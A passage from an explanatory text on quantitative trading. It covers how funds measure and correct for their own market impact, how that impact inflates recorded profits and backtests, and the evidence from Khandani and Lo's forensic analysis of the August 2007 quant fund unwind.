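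An earlier study with the same main title, *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (Brokmann, Sérié and colleagues, 2014), reached a different long-run figure. It examined 1.6 million metaorders sent by Capital Fund Management, the hedge fund that Bouchaud chairs, and found that impact fell almost to zero within about ten days. A fund that buys today often buys again tomorrow, and the later orders hold the price up, which hides the decay. Both studies corrected for this bias, but Brokmann and colleagues also had the fund's forecasts and could remove the price changes those forecasts predicted. Bucci and colleagues did not know why their investors had traded, so the third of the impact that remained in their study may partly reflect good information. Their long-run figure also depends on the curve they fitted. When they fitted a different one to the same data, the estimate fell to zero, with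 a margin of 0.19.

Bouchaud argues in *Markets never forget* that even an uninformed buyer has some lasting impact on the price, because other investors revise their estimates of value towards the new price. Gennotte and Leland describe a similar process in their account of the 1987 crash. If Bouchaud is right, a lasting price change does not prove that the original trade was well informed.

A firm can nevertheless put bounds on its footprint by adding up what remains of each recent order:

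own footprint today = Σ (direction × Y × σ × √(Q/V) × share of impact remaining)

Direction is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. Suppose a stock has fallen 4% since the firm began selling it. The firm sold 10% of a day's volume a month ago and another 4% today. With Y = 1, today's sale lowered the price by 0.4%, and the earlier sale lowered it by between 0 and 0.21%. With Y = 0.34, the two sales together lowered it by between 0.14% and 0.21%. Across these assumptions, the firm caused between 0.14 and 0.61 percentage points of the 4-point fall, as long as the market was orderly. Adding the two impacts is an approximation, because under the square-root law two orders close together have less impact than the sum of their separate impacts.

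### Why a firm's records mislead it

Most of a firm's orders follow its forecasts. If it buys 1% of a day's volume in a stock that would have risen by 0.3% anyway, and its purchase adds 0.2%, the recorded rise is 0.5%. A regression of price changes on the firm's own trades would attribute the whole rise to the trades and give Y = 2.5 instead of 1. Nicholas Westray of the asset manager AllianceBernstein explains in *Exploiting causal biases in market impact models*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, that this makes trading appear more expensive than it is, so the firm makes its trades too small.

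The bias can also go the other way. The four-stock rule buys stocks that fell yesterday. If they would have fallen another 0.3% without the fund's buying, the same true impact of 0.2% appears in the records as a fall of 0.1%, as though buying lowered prices. The fund would then trade too much. Traders who speed up or slow down in response to the price create another link between orders and price changes that is not caused by impact.

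These errors matter because impact is large compared with the profits firms seek. According to *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023), a firm that sizes a large order to maximise its profit under the square-root law loses two-thirds of the forecast gain to impact. A firm that expects a price rise of 0.9% should therefore keep buying until its impact reaches 0.6%.

Brokmann and colleagues use a simple model to show how badly an uncorrected average can mislead. They imagine an investor whose orders move the price only for an instant. The investor's forecasts are good, so prices keep moving in the predicted direction. An average over the investor's trades therefore shows a permanent impact, which consists entirely of price moves the investor predicted but did not cause. In one of their illustrations, this apparent impact is one and a half times the true momentary one.

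In a simulated market, researchers can run the same day with and without an order to measure the order's true effect on prices. *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models* (2026) tested a statistical method this way. The method estimated an average impact of 0.38 standard deviations of the earlier price movements, while the reruns showed 0.28. The method also produced plausible estimates for bursts of trading in real stocks and cryptocurrencies, but according to the paper, nobody can confirm those estimates without such reruns.

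### Randomising orders

The strongest remedy is to randomize part of the trading. After the model has chosen a stock, a direction and a size, the firm's software cancels one order in ten at random. Prices after the cancelled orders show how the market moves when the model makes a forecast but the firm does not trade on it. The difference between the average price move after executed orders and the average move after cancelled ones is the average effect of an order on the price.

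Suppose the true impact is 0.2%, the stocks' daily volatility is 2%, and price changes after different orders are independent. The firm then needs about 17,800 orders, of which it cancels about 1,780, to measure the impact to within 0.1 percentage points. At 200 orders a day, this would take about 90 trading days. If each cancelled order was worth $1 million and would have earned 0.1% after costs, the firm would give up about $1.8 million in profit. Subtracting the movement of the whole market from each stock's return reduces the noise, so the firm needs fewer orders.

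Randomising the size of orders sacrifices less profit than cancelling orders at random. The firm might multiply each order by either 0.5 or 1.5. Under the square-root law, however, the two groups' impacts differ by only about half the impact of a normal order, so the firm needs about four times as many orders as it would if it cancelled half of them. Randomising the timing costs only the gains the firm misses while it waits. If the firm delays randomly chosen orders by an hour, it can see what the price does in that hour without them, but it can't measure impact that lasts for days.

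A firm can also measure its impact by making extra trades in random directions. Capital Fund Management did this in 2010 and 2011, and Bouchaud reports in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) that the random trades had a short-term impact indistinguishable from that of the fund's normal trades, so forecasts had caused little bias in that fund's estimates of its short-term impact. Random trades cost money because the fund pays fees and moves prices against itself, with no expected gain from a forecast to offset this.

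Experiments of this kind fail in several ways:

- A trader who believes in a cancelled order may send it anyway. The firm should then compare the groups as the random draw assigned them, because the orders that traders rescue are not a random selection.
- The trading software may notice the next morning that the fund holds too little of the stock and buy it then. To measure impact over ten days, the firm has to block the order for ten days.
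- The fund goes on trading similar stocks, and those trades may also move the price of the stock it left alone. The comparison then understates the fund's footprint.
- Results from calm months describe orders of normal size, one at a time. They do not reveal what would happen if the fund had to sell everything in a week.

Randomising also leaves other firms' trades in both groups. The comparison therefore measures the firm's own effect on prices, but it cannot distinguish whether the forecast was good or other firms pushed the price up by buying on the same forecast.

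Westray and Kevin Webster have proposed a method called causal regularisation that needs fewer random trades. Random trades give a firm unbiased data, but it has far fewer of them than of its ordinary, biased records. The firm fits its impact model to the ordinary records with a penalty that pulls the estimates towards smaller values, and uses the random trades only to set the strength of the penalty. In *Getting More for Less*, Webster and Westray (2025) claim that this gives more reliable conclusions from small experiments than standard methods do. Their evidence came from simulated data, and according to the Risk.net article, nobody had yet tried the method in live trading.

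### Trades made for other reasons

A firm that will not randomise its trades can measure its effect on prices using trades that its forecasts did not cause. When a client deposits $50 million, for example, the fund buys a little more of everything it already holds. The client determines the timing, so price changes that day should have little to do with new forecasts. Withdrawals provide the same test for sales. The method costs almost nothing because the trades happen anyway and the firm only has to record the reason for each one.

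Separating informed from uninformed trades matters most for measuring lasting impact. Bucci and colleagues mention a study by Gomes and Waelbroeck in which the impact of uninformed trades appeared to fall to zero, and Brokmann and colleagues report that informed trades in the same study kept about two-thirds of their impact. A firm that pooled the two kinds would overestimate how long its own effect on prices lasts.

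The weakness is that client money does not arrive at random. Clients tend to invest after good results, when the fund's stocks may still be rising for other reasons. They may also put money into several similar funds in the same week, so the price change includes the effect of all those funds' purchases. *Ponzi Funds* (2024), a paper that Bouchaud co-wrote, describes a circular problem in which investors cannot tell skill from price impact, so they send money to funds whose own purchases raised their returns. Finally, the fund holds its stocks because it forecast that they would rise. If its forecasts look months ahead, a deposit makes it buy more of those stocks while the forecasts still apply.

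Managers can also spoil the comparison by waiting for a good moment to invest the deposit, because the timing then depends on a forecast. A firm can reduce this problem by using the date the money arrived rather than the date of the trades.

### Including the forecast in the regression

The weakest remedy uses only ordinary trades and tries to subtract the forecast's contribution. Brokmann and colleagues explained each day's return with the fund's recent orders and its recent forecasts together:

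return today = Σ G(s) × impact of the order sent s days ago + Σ H(s) × forecast made s days ago + other influences

The coefficients G measure how the impact of one order develops over time, and H measures how much of the price change the forecasts explain. The fund placed its orders in stock markets in Europe, the United States, Japan and Australia between 2011 and 2013, and they were typically between 0.1% and 5% of volume. Before any correction, the impact seemed to stay level for days. Correcting for the fund's other orders removed most of that apparent persistence. Correcting for its forecasts removed a little more, since they looked 10 to 100 days ahead and little of the predicted movement happened within the ten days.

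The calculation takes little work for a firm that recorded every order and forecast when it made them. It fails if the fund always buys in exact proportion to its forecast, because the two sums then move together and the regression can't separate their effects on the return. In practice, risk limits, cash constraints and existing holdings make orders vary somewhat for a given forecast. But the regression still counts a trader's unrecorded judgement as impact. And if other firms act on the same forecast, H includes the effect of their trades.

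Brokmann and colleagues acknowledge another weakness: their equation adds up the impacts of separate orders, while the square-root law implies that impacts do not simply add. If five days of orders really acted as one metaorder, the regression would show that about 60% of the impact had decayed even if none had. The researchers repeated the analysis with pairs of days and found much the same result, which makes this error less likely but does not rule it out.

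### Profit that disappears on exit

A firm that ignores its own impact on prices will also misjudge its profits. Funds normally value their holdings at the latest market price. When a fund buys more of a stock it already owns, it raises the price, which also raises the recorded value of the shares it bought earlier.

Suppose a fund picks a $100 stock by tossing a coin. One million shares of the stock trade each day, σ is 2% and Y is 1. Clients keep adding money, so the fund buys more each day for four days. To keep the arithmetic simple, the four days count as one metaorder, no impact decays in between, and there is no news.

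| Day | Shares bought | Shares held | Closing price | Average price paid | Profit at closing price | Profit if the fund sold everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | $100.20 | $100.13 | +$667 | −$667 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 40,000 | $100.40 | $100.27 | +$5,333 | −$5,333 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 90,000 | $100.60 | $100.40 | +$18,000 | −$18,000 |
| 4 | 70,000 | 160,000 | $100.80 | $100.53 | +$42,667 | −$42,667 |

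The coin toss has produced four winning days in a row. When the fund sells its 160,000 shares, the same law applies in reverse, and the price falls from $100.80 to $100.00. The fund receives an average of $100.27 per share, having paid $100.53, and loses $42,667.

The last column shows the impact-adjusted profit, which values a position at what the fund would receive for selling all of it. Caccioli and colleagues propose the formula

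value = current price × Q × (1 − ⅔ × I)

where I is the expected impact of selling the whole position. In a talk at Imperial College London, Webster built on their paper and proved, for a standard model of temporary impact, that a fund's own trading always inflates its profit at market prices. The artificial part either shrinks gradually or vanishes when the fund sells.

Waiting to sell does not help the fund in the table. Once its impact has decayed to two-thirds of its peak, the price is $100.53, which is the average price the fund paid, so the recorded profit is zero. At one-third, the fund has a recorded loss of $42,667 before it has sold any shares. It can postpone that loss only by continuing to buy. The example also favors the fund by assuming that the price falls as slowly when it sells as it rose when it bought. In *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact*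 (2014), when a fund switches from heavy buying to heavy selling, few buyers remain below the current price, so the price falls faster than it rose.

Simulations reproduce the effect. *ABIDES* (2019) introduced a simulated stock market for research and included a trader that bid for a fixed proportion of the shares on offer. The trader's average profit rose from $2,633 when it bid for 30% of the shares to $12,502 when it bid for 190%, because larger purchases raised the price further.

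Borrowing makes the illusion dangerous. As a fund builds a position, its buying inflates the price and therefore its recorded capital, so its leverage looks lower than it is. When it starts to sell, the price falls faster than the position shrinks, and leverage rises at first. Caccioli and colleagues calculate that a fund with a single position cannot sell all of it and repay its debts if leverage multiplied by I, the fraction by which selling everything would lower the price, exceeds 1.5. At a leverage of 9:1, the limit is a price drop of about 17%. They consider such a failure unlikely for heavily traded stocks, but possible even at low leverage for assets such as credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure against a borrower's default.

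A firm can check whether its own trading is creating a strategy's profits by comparing the days when the strategy was growing with the days when its size was constant or shrinking. If nearly all of the profit comes from the growing days, the firm's own effect on prices is a likely cause. Firms also tend to expand strategies that are doing well, so the comparison is more convincing when something unrelated to performance, such as a fixed schedule, determined the growth.

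### Backtests and retraining on prices the firm moved

A backtest leaves out a firm's impact on prices if the firm was not trading during the test period. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (2026), a test for simulated markets, a replay of real trading records matches the statistics of the real market perfectly but shows no impact.

If the firm was trading, the recorded prices already include its impact, and the backtest counts that impact as evidence for the forecast. Suppose the fund in the table later tests its coin-toss signal with a small position of 10,000 shares. The backtest buys at $100 and sells four days later at $100.80, a gain of 0.80%. It deducts 0.27% for the impact of this small purchase and sale, and reports a profit of 0.53%. Even a careful deduction for trading costs does not remove the error, because the error is in the recorded prices. A new signal that happened to choose the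 same stock would look just as profitable.

Retraining turns this into a feedback loop. A model fitted to those four days learns that the signal precedes a rise of 0.2% a day, so its forecasts become more confident and the fund buys more. After the fund sells, the records show a signal that worked and then stopped working. This looks exactly like a regime change, although nothing outside the fund has changed.

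To reduce the contamination, a firm can use the footprint formula above to subtract the remaining impact of its past orders from the recorded prices. It then tests the model on the adjusted prices and deducts the expected impact of the simulated orders. The result depends heavily on Y. If the true value in the example is 1 and the firm uses 0.34, it removes only 0.27 points of the 0.80% rise, and the test mistakes the other 0.53 points for skill. Using 1 when the true value is 0.34 can make a good signal look bad. The firm can run the test with both values to see whether its decision to keep the model depends on Y.

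The backtest cannot show which value is right, because the cost of impact cannot be observed directly. *Convex Modeling of Price Cross-Impact over Time* (2026) calculates that cost with one of the models it compares, so that model will naturally look accurate. The paper reports this limitation and calls it standard in such tests.

Orders that the firm cancelled at random provide a better check because the prices that followed do not include those orders' impact. The firm can keep this data out of retraining and use it to score the new model, much as the operator of an AI system can use a holdout. It still has to exclude cases in which it traded the same stock shortly before or after, and the prices still include the effect of everyone else who followed the same signal.

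## Recognising a hidden unwind from prices: August 2007

A firm can learn its own effect on prices by cancelling orders at random, but it can't learn how much other firms are selling this way. It usually has to infer that from public prices and volumes. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the world's most successful quantitative funds lost money at the same time. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to work out why without seeing anyone's positions.

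Khandani and Lo cite newspaper reports that a Renaissance Technologies fund was down 8.7% for the month, a Highbridge fund was down 18%, and a Goldman Sachs fund had lost more than 30% in a week. These funds traded shares, not the American mortgage debt that had been hurting credit funds since June, and most of them were market-neutral. No other type of hedge fund reported major losses on the Tuesday and Wednesday. The funds and the banks that lent to them kept the funds' positions secret.

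### A simple portfolio as a measuring instrument

Khandani and Lo applied the contrarian rule from the four-stock example, which buys yesterday's losers and sells yesterday's winners short, to nearly all American common shares (3,724 in 2007). They calculated its return with $1 of long and $1 of short positions per dollar of capital. They wanted a portfolio whose returns would change visibly if a fund somewhere was liquidating, and did not claim that anyone traded exactly this way.

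Suppose a fund owns stock L, is short of stock S, and takes three days to close both positions. Its orders push L down 1% a day and S up 1% a day. On the fourth day the fund has finished trading, and each price reverses two of the three percentage points it moved.

| Day | Stock L | Stock S | Contrarian position, set by the previous day's returns | Contrarian return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1% | +1% | None | 0% |
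| 2 | −1% | +1% | Long L, short S | −2% |
| 3 | −1% | +1% | Long L, short S | −2% |
| 4 | +2% | −2% | Long L, short S | +4% |

The contrarian rule buys what the fund has just sold. It makes money if the price pressure fades by the next day, and loses money if the fund keeps selling. It also loses when well-informed traders push prices steadily towards a new level, so a loss is evidence of a trend but isn't enough to identify the cause.

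The returns for the week of 6 August look much like those in the example. The third column divides each return by 0.52%, the rule's daily standard deviation in 2006.

| Date | Contrarian return | In standard deviations | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 6 August | +0.50% | +1.0 | +2.42% |
| Tue 7 August | −1.16% | −2.2 | +0.62% |
| Wed 8 August | −2.83% | −5.4 | +1.44% |
| Thu 9 August | −2.86% | −5.5 | −2.95% |
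| Fri 10 August | +5.92% | +11.4 | +0.04% |

The three losses add up to 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations for a three-day period. Khandani and Lo used the standard deviation from 2006 because August's returns had inflated the 2007 figure. With the 2007 daily figure of 0.72%, the same loss is only 5.5 standard deviations. A firm that keeps updating its estimate of normal volatility during an unwind will therefore underestimate how abnormal the losses are. A firm that checked only weekly returns would have noticed nothing, because the rule lost just 0.43% over the whole week.

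### From the losses to an unwind

Khandani and Lo propose that one or more large market-neutral funds closed their portfolios quickly, and that the price impact hurt everyone with similar holdings. Other funds then cut their own positions and made the losses worse. Khandani and Lo argue for this "unwind hypothesis" by eliminating other explanations.

Nine indices of shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and volatility made no unusual moves on 7 and 8 August, and the S&P 500 rose on both days. Bad news about companies in general, or heavy selling by funds that only own shares, would have lowered the index. The sellers must therefore have been buying about as much as they sold, as a fund does when it closes a market-neutral portfolio.

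The losses were also heaviest in stocks that such funds were likely to hold. When Khandani and Lo divided the market into ten groups by company size, the rule lost 9.3% over three days in the fourth-smallest group and 3.5% in the largest, but gained 2.5% in the smallest. Large stocks offered this kind of strategy too little profit, and big funds could not trade the smallest ones in volume. But the pattern is uneven, since the sixth and seventh groups lost less than the eighth.

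The timing suggests that credit losses prompted the selling. Funds need several business days after the end of a month to value their holdings, so managers may have first seen the full extent of July's credit losses in the second week of August. A fund that needed cash would have sold its shares first because they were the easiest to sell. This evidence is circumstantial, since many other causes could have produced losses in early August.

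Thursday is harder to interpret because the S&P 500 fell by almost 3%. Khandani and Lo attribute part of the fall to other share funds reducing their risk. They also note that the French bank BNP Paribas had suspended withdrawals from three mortgage-related funds and that central banks were injecting cash into money markets. This outside news could explain much of the day's price movement.

Khandani and Lo's final piece of evidence for an unwind is Friday's rebound. If a regime change had ended the strategies' profits, prices should have stayed near their new levels. Instead, the rule recovered most of its loss in one day, either because the selling had stopped or because new investors had spotted bargains.

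Khandani and Lo also checked whether the contrarian rule loses money in any crisis. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and bond-trading funds such as Long-Term Capital Management had to sell into falling markets. The rule gained 0.96% on the day of the default and made money on most days that month. Khandani and Lo suggest three reasons why share strategies escaped in 1998 but not in 2007: in 1998 fewer firms combined bond and share trading, less capital followed these share strategies, and the funds used less leverage.

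Their figures for 1998 also weaken their argument from the rebound on Friday, 10 August 2007. The rule gained 6.59% on 1 September 1998, more than on that Friday, although it had lost only 1.62% the day before. So a huge one-day gain can occur without three days of heavy losses before it. Friday's rebound is good evidence of an unwind only in combination with the heavy losses of the previous three days and the calm market on Tuesday and Wednesday.

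Khandani and Lo imagine many funds that buy every stock with an odd identification number and short every stock with an even one. If one large fund liquidates, all of them lose money. The strategy never had any economic logic, so the losses can't mean that its logic has stopped working. Losses during an unwind are therefore poor evidence about whether a model's forecasts are still good.

### Twelve years of falling profits

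The contrarian rule had been getting less profitable for years before August 2007. Its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. No fund could have earned 1.38% a day, because that would have required trading 4,781 stocks every day at no cost, but the downward trend is clear. Khandani and Lo attribute it to competition, better technology, changes in how exchanges work and lower volatility.

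Part of this decline probably came from crowding, since funds that buy the same losing stocks leave less profit for one another. A firm watching only its own results could not distinguish this from a regime change.

The decline also helps to explain the sudden losses. To earn the average return of 1998, a fund in 2007 needed positions about 4.5 times as large relative to its capital. The rule's basic version has leverage of 2:1, so the fund needed almost 9:1. Khandani and Lo had no data on how much the funds borrowed, and the calculation assumes that managers tried to keep returns at their old level. If many did, their losses were several times those in the table, and even a modest loss would have forced them to sell.

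### Evidence from trading volume

A year later, Khandani and Lo tested the hypothesis with different portfolios and with records of individual trades. They ranked the 1,500 stocks in a broad S&P index by each of five factors: the ratios of book value, earnings and cash flow to price, and momentum in price and in earnings. For each factor, they bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth.

From the start of July 2007, the three value portfolios fell steadily while the two momentum portfolios rose. That alone does not show that anyone was unwinding. Stocks that look cheap often belong to companies in financial trouble, and a credit crisis would lower their prices in any case. Khandani and Lo therefore looked at volume as well. For each day, they related each stock's turnover, the fraction of its shares that changed hands, to its rankings:

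turnover = γ + Σ δ_f × |decile_f − 5.5| + other influences

Here decile_f is the stock's rank from 1 to 10 on factor f. A fund that closes a factor portfolio sells stocks at one end of the ranking, buys back stocks at the other, and trades little in the middle. The term |decile_f − 5.5| measures distance from the middle, and δ_f is the extra turnover for each step away from it. If δ_f is 0.25 percentage points, a stock in the tenth decile has turnover one percentage point higher than a stock in the sixth.

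From late July, the five factors explained a growing share of the differences in turnover between stocks, reaching over 10% in early August. This share had never passed 5% before July, but stayed above that level in the last three months of the data. A similar regression explained 13.9% of the differences in returns on 8 August, the highest figure of the year. Khandani and Lo conclude that funds were unwinding factor portfolios from July until the end of 2007.

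The turnover regression doesn't distinguish buying from selling, so funds building factor portfolios would produce the same volume pattern as funds closing them. Falling prices in the value portfolios suggest closing, but prices in the momentum portfolios were rising for most of July. The factors also left most of the variation in turnover unexplained, even at the peak.

### Unwinding by the minute

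Khandani and Lo then tested a faster version of the contrarian rule using data on about 805 million trades from July to September. Every five minutes, the rule bought the tenth of stocks with the lowest returns over the previous five minutes, shorted the tenth with the highest, and held both for the next five. This imitates a market maker, who buys when others are in a hurry to sell and profits when the price recovers.

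On ordinary days the fast rule made a small profit. It lost an average of 1.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per five-minute period on 6 August, 1.1 on 7 August and 18.7 on 8 August. The standard deviation in July was 1.6. The rule made money again from 14 August.

The effect of holding positions for longer helps to show what was moving prices. Khandani and Lo model two forces. Temporary imbalances push single stocks away from their usual price and then fade, which earns the rule money. A common force, such as the liquidation of a factor portfolio, moves many stocks at once and costs the rule money if it persists. In a simplified form of their result, the expected profit from holding a position for q periods is proportional to

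(1 − θ^q)/2 − V × (ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^q)

Here θ sets how slowly temporary imbalances fade, and ρ is the correlation between the common force in one period and the next. V measures how strong the common force is compared with the imbalances and how differently stocks respond to it. The values that Khandani and Lo chose for illustration, θ = 0.5 and V = 3.125, give these profits:

| Persistence of the common force (ρ) | Held for 1 period | Held for 5 periods |
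|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.48 |
| 0.1 | −0.06 | +0.14 |
| 0.3 | −0.69 | −0.85 |

Without a persistent trend in prices, holding a position for longer earns more. A weak trend causes an early loss that later turns into a profit, while a strong trend causes a loss that grows with time.

In most weeks that summer, the fast rule earned more when it held positions longer. On 8 August it lost 18.7 basis points on positions held for five minutes and 62.5 on those held for an hour, as it would in a strong trend. Over several days, the pattern matched a weak trend. A daily contrarian portfolio based on Monday's returns was down 1.47% after one day but up 3.44% after five. Prices trended within each day and reversed within a week, as expected if someone had to sell quickly and then finished.

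To find out when the selling started, Khandani and Lo ran the fast rule separately on the stocks at the extremes of each factor. They identified two bursts before the main losses. During the first, from about 10:45 to 11:30 on 1 August, the book-value and earnings portfolios fell while the other three rose slightly. This suggests that someone was closing a portfolio that was long on the first two factors and short on the rest. The second lasted from the market's opening on 6 August until about 13:00.

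In the second burst, the portfolio seemed to be long on book value, cash flow and price momentum, and short on earnings and earnings momentum. The portfolios inferred from the two bursts match on only two of the five factors, book value and earnings momentum. Either different funds were selling on the two days, or five-minute returns are too noisy to identify a fund's holdings this precisely. Khandani and Lo also picked the start and end times by eye from charts rather than with a statistical test.

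### When market makers step back

On 8 August the fast rule lost money in every group of stocks, whether Khandani and Lo sorted them by size, factor or industry. But factor-related trading was not much heavier than it had been earlier in the week, except in the price-momentum stocks. If the selling had not increased much, something else must have made prices move further.

Their explanation is that some market makers had stopped trading. By 2007 many hedge funds were buying and selling at short notice as market makers do, but they had no official market maker's duty to keep trading in bad conditions. After losing money on 6 and 7 August, these funds were free to stop. In the earlier equation for price changes, an unwind increases net selling, while the departure of market makers increases λ, the price impact of each dollar sold.

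The direct evidence for their departure is weaker. In the second study's estimates, price impact had already risen to 1.5 times its 2 July level by 26 July. It jumped again on 10 August, the day prices recovered and two days after the supposed departure.

Khandani and Lo illustrate the July increase by calculating that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved the price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. This comparison depends on their assumption that impact grows with the logarithm of trade size. Under the square-root law, a trade must be 2.25 times as large to have 1.5 times the impact, so the equivalent trade on 2 July would have been only $11,250.

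### Finding the stocks where it began

The same five-minute portfolios can show which stocks were most involved in the selling. For each stock, Khandani and Lo counted in how many of the 76 five-minute periods on 6 August the fast rule lost money on it. The rule loses repeatedly on a stock that keeps falling or keeps rising.

By chance alone, a stock should cause about 7.6 losses in a day, because it has a one-in-five probability of being in the portfolio and, once there, a one-in-two probability of losing money. The mortgage insurer Radian caused 35, the home builder Standard Pacific 34 and the mortgage lender IndyMac 29. Many of the 50 highest-scoring stocks were in financial companies, which often looked cheap relative to book value and had falling earnings. Khandani and Lo conclude that the unwind began in a portfolio holding such stocks.

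The calculation assumes, however, that every stock is equally likely to have one of the most extreme returns. A very volatile stock could be in the portfolio in almost every period, in which case chance alone would produce about 38 losses. Radian was volatile that day, ranging from $17.44 to $24.50 before closing only four cents below its opening price. News about mortgages made mortgage companies volatile in August 2007, so the stocks with high counts may have been those most affected by the news rather than those a fund was liquidating. Telling the two apart would require comparing each stock with others of similar volatility.

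### "25-standard deviation moves"

David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal distribution with a constant standard deviation, nobody should ever see even one such day. Khandani and Lo conclude that either extreme returns are far more common than a normal distribution implies or the standard deviation sometimes rises sharply.

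A made-up example illustrates the second possibility. If the standard deviation of a fund's daily returns is 0.2% in calm months, a 5% loss in one day is a 25-standard-deviation event. If an unwind raises the standard deviation to 2%, the same loss is a 2.5-standard-deviation event. Viniar's number therefore measured how badly the bank's risk estimate fitted that week rather than how rare the losses were.

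Matthew Rothman, an analyst at Lehman Brothers, blamed the risk models for leaving out the contagion that quantitative managers cause among themselves. According to Khandani and Lo, this misled the funds in two ways. Past returns contained no liquidation of this kind, so a model fitted to them could not predict its effects. Funds that buy losers and sell winners also dampen price movements in normal times, which made the strategies look safer, and managers used the low volatility to justify more leverage.

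A firm that believes it has had 25 standard deviations of bad luck, as Viniar's remark implies, has no reason to change its model, but a firm that accepts Rothman's explanation needs to find out how many others hold the same positions.

### Reconstructing a portfolio from correlations

Khandani and Lo had to guess which factors the seller's portfolio followed. Cont and Wagalath (2012) take a more general approach in *Fire sales forensics*. They show how large forced sales change the volatilities and correlations of asset returns, and use those changes to test whether fire sales took place and to estimate their size.

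In a simplified version with the four stocks from the earlier example, suppose a fund is closing positions of $30 million short in A, $10 million short in B, $10 million long in C and $30 million long in D. If a dollar of trading has the same impact in each stock, the price effects are in the ratio +3, +1, −1 and −3. Suppose also the fund trades faster on some days than on others, for reasons unrelated to the day's news. On fast days, A and B rise together while C and D fall.

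The covariance of two stocks measures how much their returns move together. The fund's trading changes it by an amount proportional to the product of the two effects:

| Pair | A and B | A and C | A and D | B and C | B and D | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in covariance | +3 | −3 | −9 | −1 | −3 | +3 |

An outsider who sees only these six numbers can work out the size of each effect. Multiplying the change for C and D by the change for A and D, then dividing by the change for A and C, gives (3 × −9)/(−3) = 9. This is the square of D's effect, so D's effect is 3 in size. The same method gives the other sizes.

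We can also check whether one portfolio caused all the changes. If it did, multiplying the change for A and B by the change for C and D must give the same result as the other two ways of splitting the four stocks into pairs. Here all three products are 9. If they differed by more than random variation allows, a single liquidation could not explain the changes.

The six numbers would be the same if the fund had been long on A and B and short on C and D, so an observer needs the direction of prices to know which stocks it sold. The observer must also know the price impact per dollar to calculate how many dollars' worth it sold. A fund that sold exactly the same amount every day would not change the covariances at all, but the contrarian rule works best in that case, so the two methods complement each other. In Cont and Wagalath's model, losses trigger the selling, so its pace varies with the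 fund's returns and the calculation is more complicated than in this example.

An unwind like the one Khandani and Lo infer for August 2007 would be easy to miss in a simple average of correlations between stocks. When investors sell ordinary share portfolios, nearly all stocks fall together and the average rises. Cont and Wagalath's 2013 slides for *Fire Sales Forensics* show this average spiking for S&P 500 stocks after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. When a fund closes a market-neutral portfolio, correlations rise between some pairs of stocks and fall between others. In a portfolio of hundreds of stocks, these changes largely cancel out in the average, so an observer would have to examine the pairs separately.

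This requires a lot of data. The 1,500 stocks in the second study form more than a million pairs, while a week of daily returns provides only five observations of each. The method also has to assume how the stocks would have moved together without the forced sales. In August 2007, fears about mortgages could have made bank shares move together even if no fund had been selling them. A shift in correlations can therefore be mistaken for a liquidation, just as a trend caused by news can be when using the contrarian rule.

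Even a correct reconstruction from prices may not describe a single fund. *Running For The Exit* models a fund that is forced to sell when its investors withdraw, while other traders short the assets it holds. Both the forced sales and the short selling can create correlations between otherwise unrelated assets. The portfolio inferred from prices therefore combines the trades of everyone trading in that direction, including people who have never used the fund's model.

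### No confirmed seller

Khandani and Lo have only indirect evidence, so they cannot identify a seller or tell which of two possible causes started the unwind. A large firm with mortgage losses may have sold its shares to raise cash, or several quantitative managers may each have thought it prudent to reduce leverage, without realizing how many others held the same stocks. The difference matters to another fund with similar holdings because one firm's sale ends when it has sold enough, while many managers reacting to each other's losses can keep selling for as long as prices keep falling.

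Their simulated portfolios also covered only American shares and ignored trading costs. Goldman Sachs Asset Management found signs of similar unwinding in Japan, Britain and the rest of Europe, which makes a purely American explanation less likely but doesn't identify the seller either.

Khandani and Lo wrote in 2007 that some professionals already knew what had happened, but withdrew that claim a year later because even those directly involved might not have understood what was going on around them. A fund knew its own trades, and a bank knew its clients' trades, but probably nobody saw all of the selling.

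Much of the case also depends on Friday's rebound, which nobody had seen when funds were deciding on Wednesday and Thursday whether to sell. But on Thursday 9 August, while the losses were still growing, Rothman published a note that blamed them on funds reducing their leverage in an illiquid market. He based it on the simultaneous poor returns of well-known factors, which any fund could have calculated that day. Those returns could suggest an unwind but not show how much the sellers had left to sell.

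## Measuring crowding and finding out who is selling

No public record shows how many funds hold the same stocks or how much they still have to sell. A firm has to estimate both from incomplete evidence, such as lists of holdings, figures from the banks that lend to hedge funds, and the prices and trades of the stocks it holds.

Every sale is also a purchase, so by Bouchaud's definition a trade is crowded only if the investors on one side are more likely to act together than those on the other. Suppose ten funds with similar models each sell $10 million of a stock. The buyers of that $100 million are an index fund investing new deposits, a company buying back its own shares, and several thousand individuals. The ten funds will probably all sell again tomorrow, because they follow the same signal, but the buyers have no common reason to return. Measuring crowding therefore requires measuring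 how closely investors' trades are correlated.

### Comparing holdings

Large American investment managers must report their holdings of US-listed shares and options every quarter on Form 13F. A simple way to measure the overlap between two funds is to take the smaller of each stock's weights in the two portfolios and add these up. If one fund has 60% in stock A and 40% in stock B, and another has 30% in A and 70% in C, the overlap is 30%. Dividing the funds' combined holding of a stock by its daily trading volume shows roughly how hard it would be for them all to sell their shares.

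Freedom Bunker's *From Druckenmiller’s Chip Dump To Aschenbrenner’s $18.7 Billion Vanishing Act* (2026) compares ten of these filings and lists what they omit: short positions, bonds, and swaps, which are contracts that let a fund profit from a share without owning it. The filings also appear with a delay, and those for 30 September 2026 came out on 16 November, eleven days after a severe fall in technology stocks.

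Funds that hold the same stock may also trade it in opposite directions. In the third quarter of 2026, Stanley Druckenmiller's family office nearly tripled its position in the disk-drive maker Seagate, while the hedge fund Lone Pine sold its entire $965 million stake. A measure of overlap based on the June filings would have counted Seagate as a shared position, although the two firms' later trades partly offset each other.

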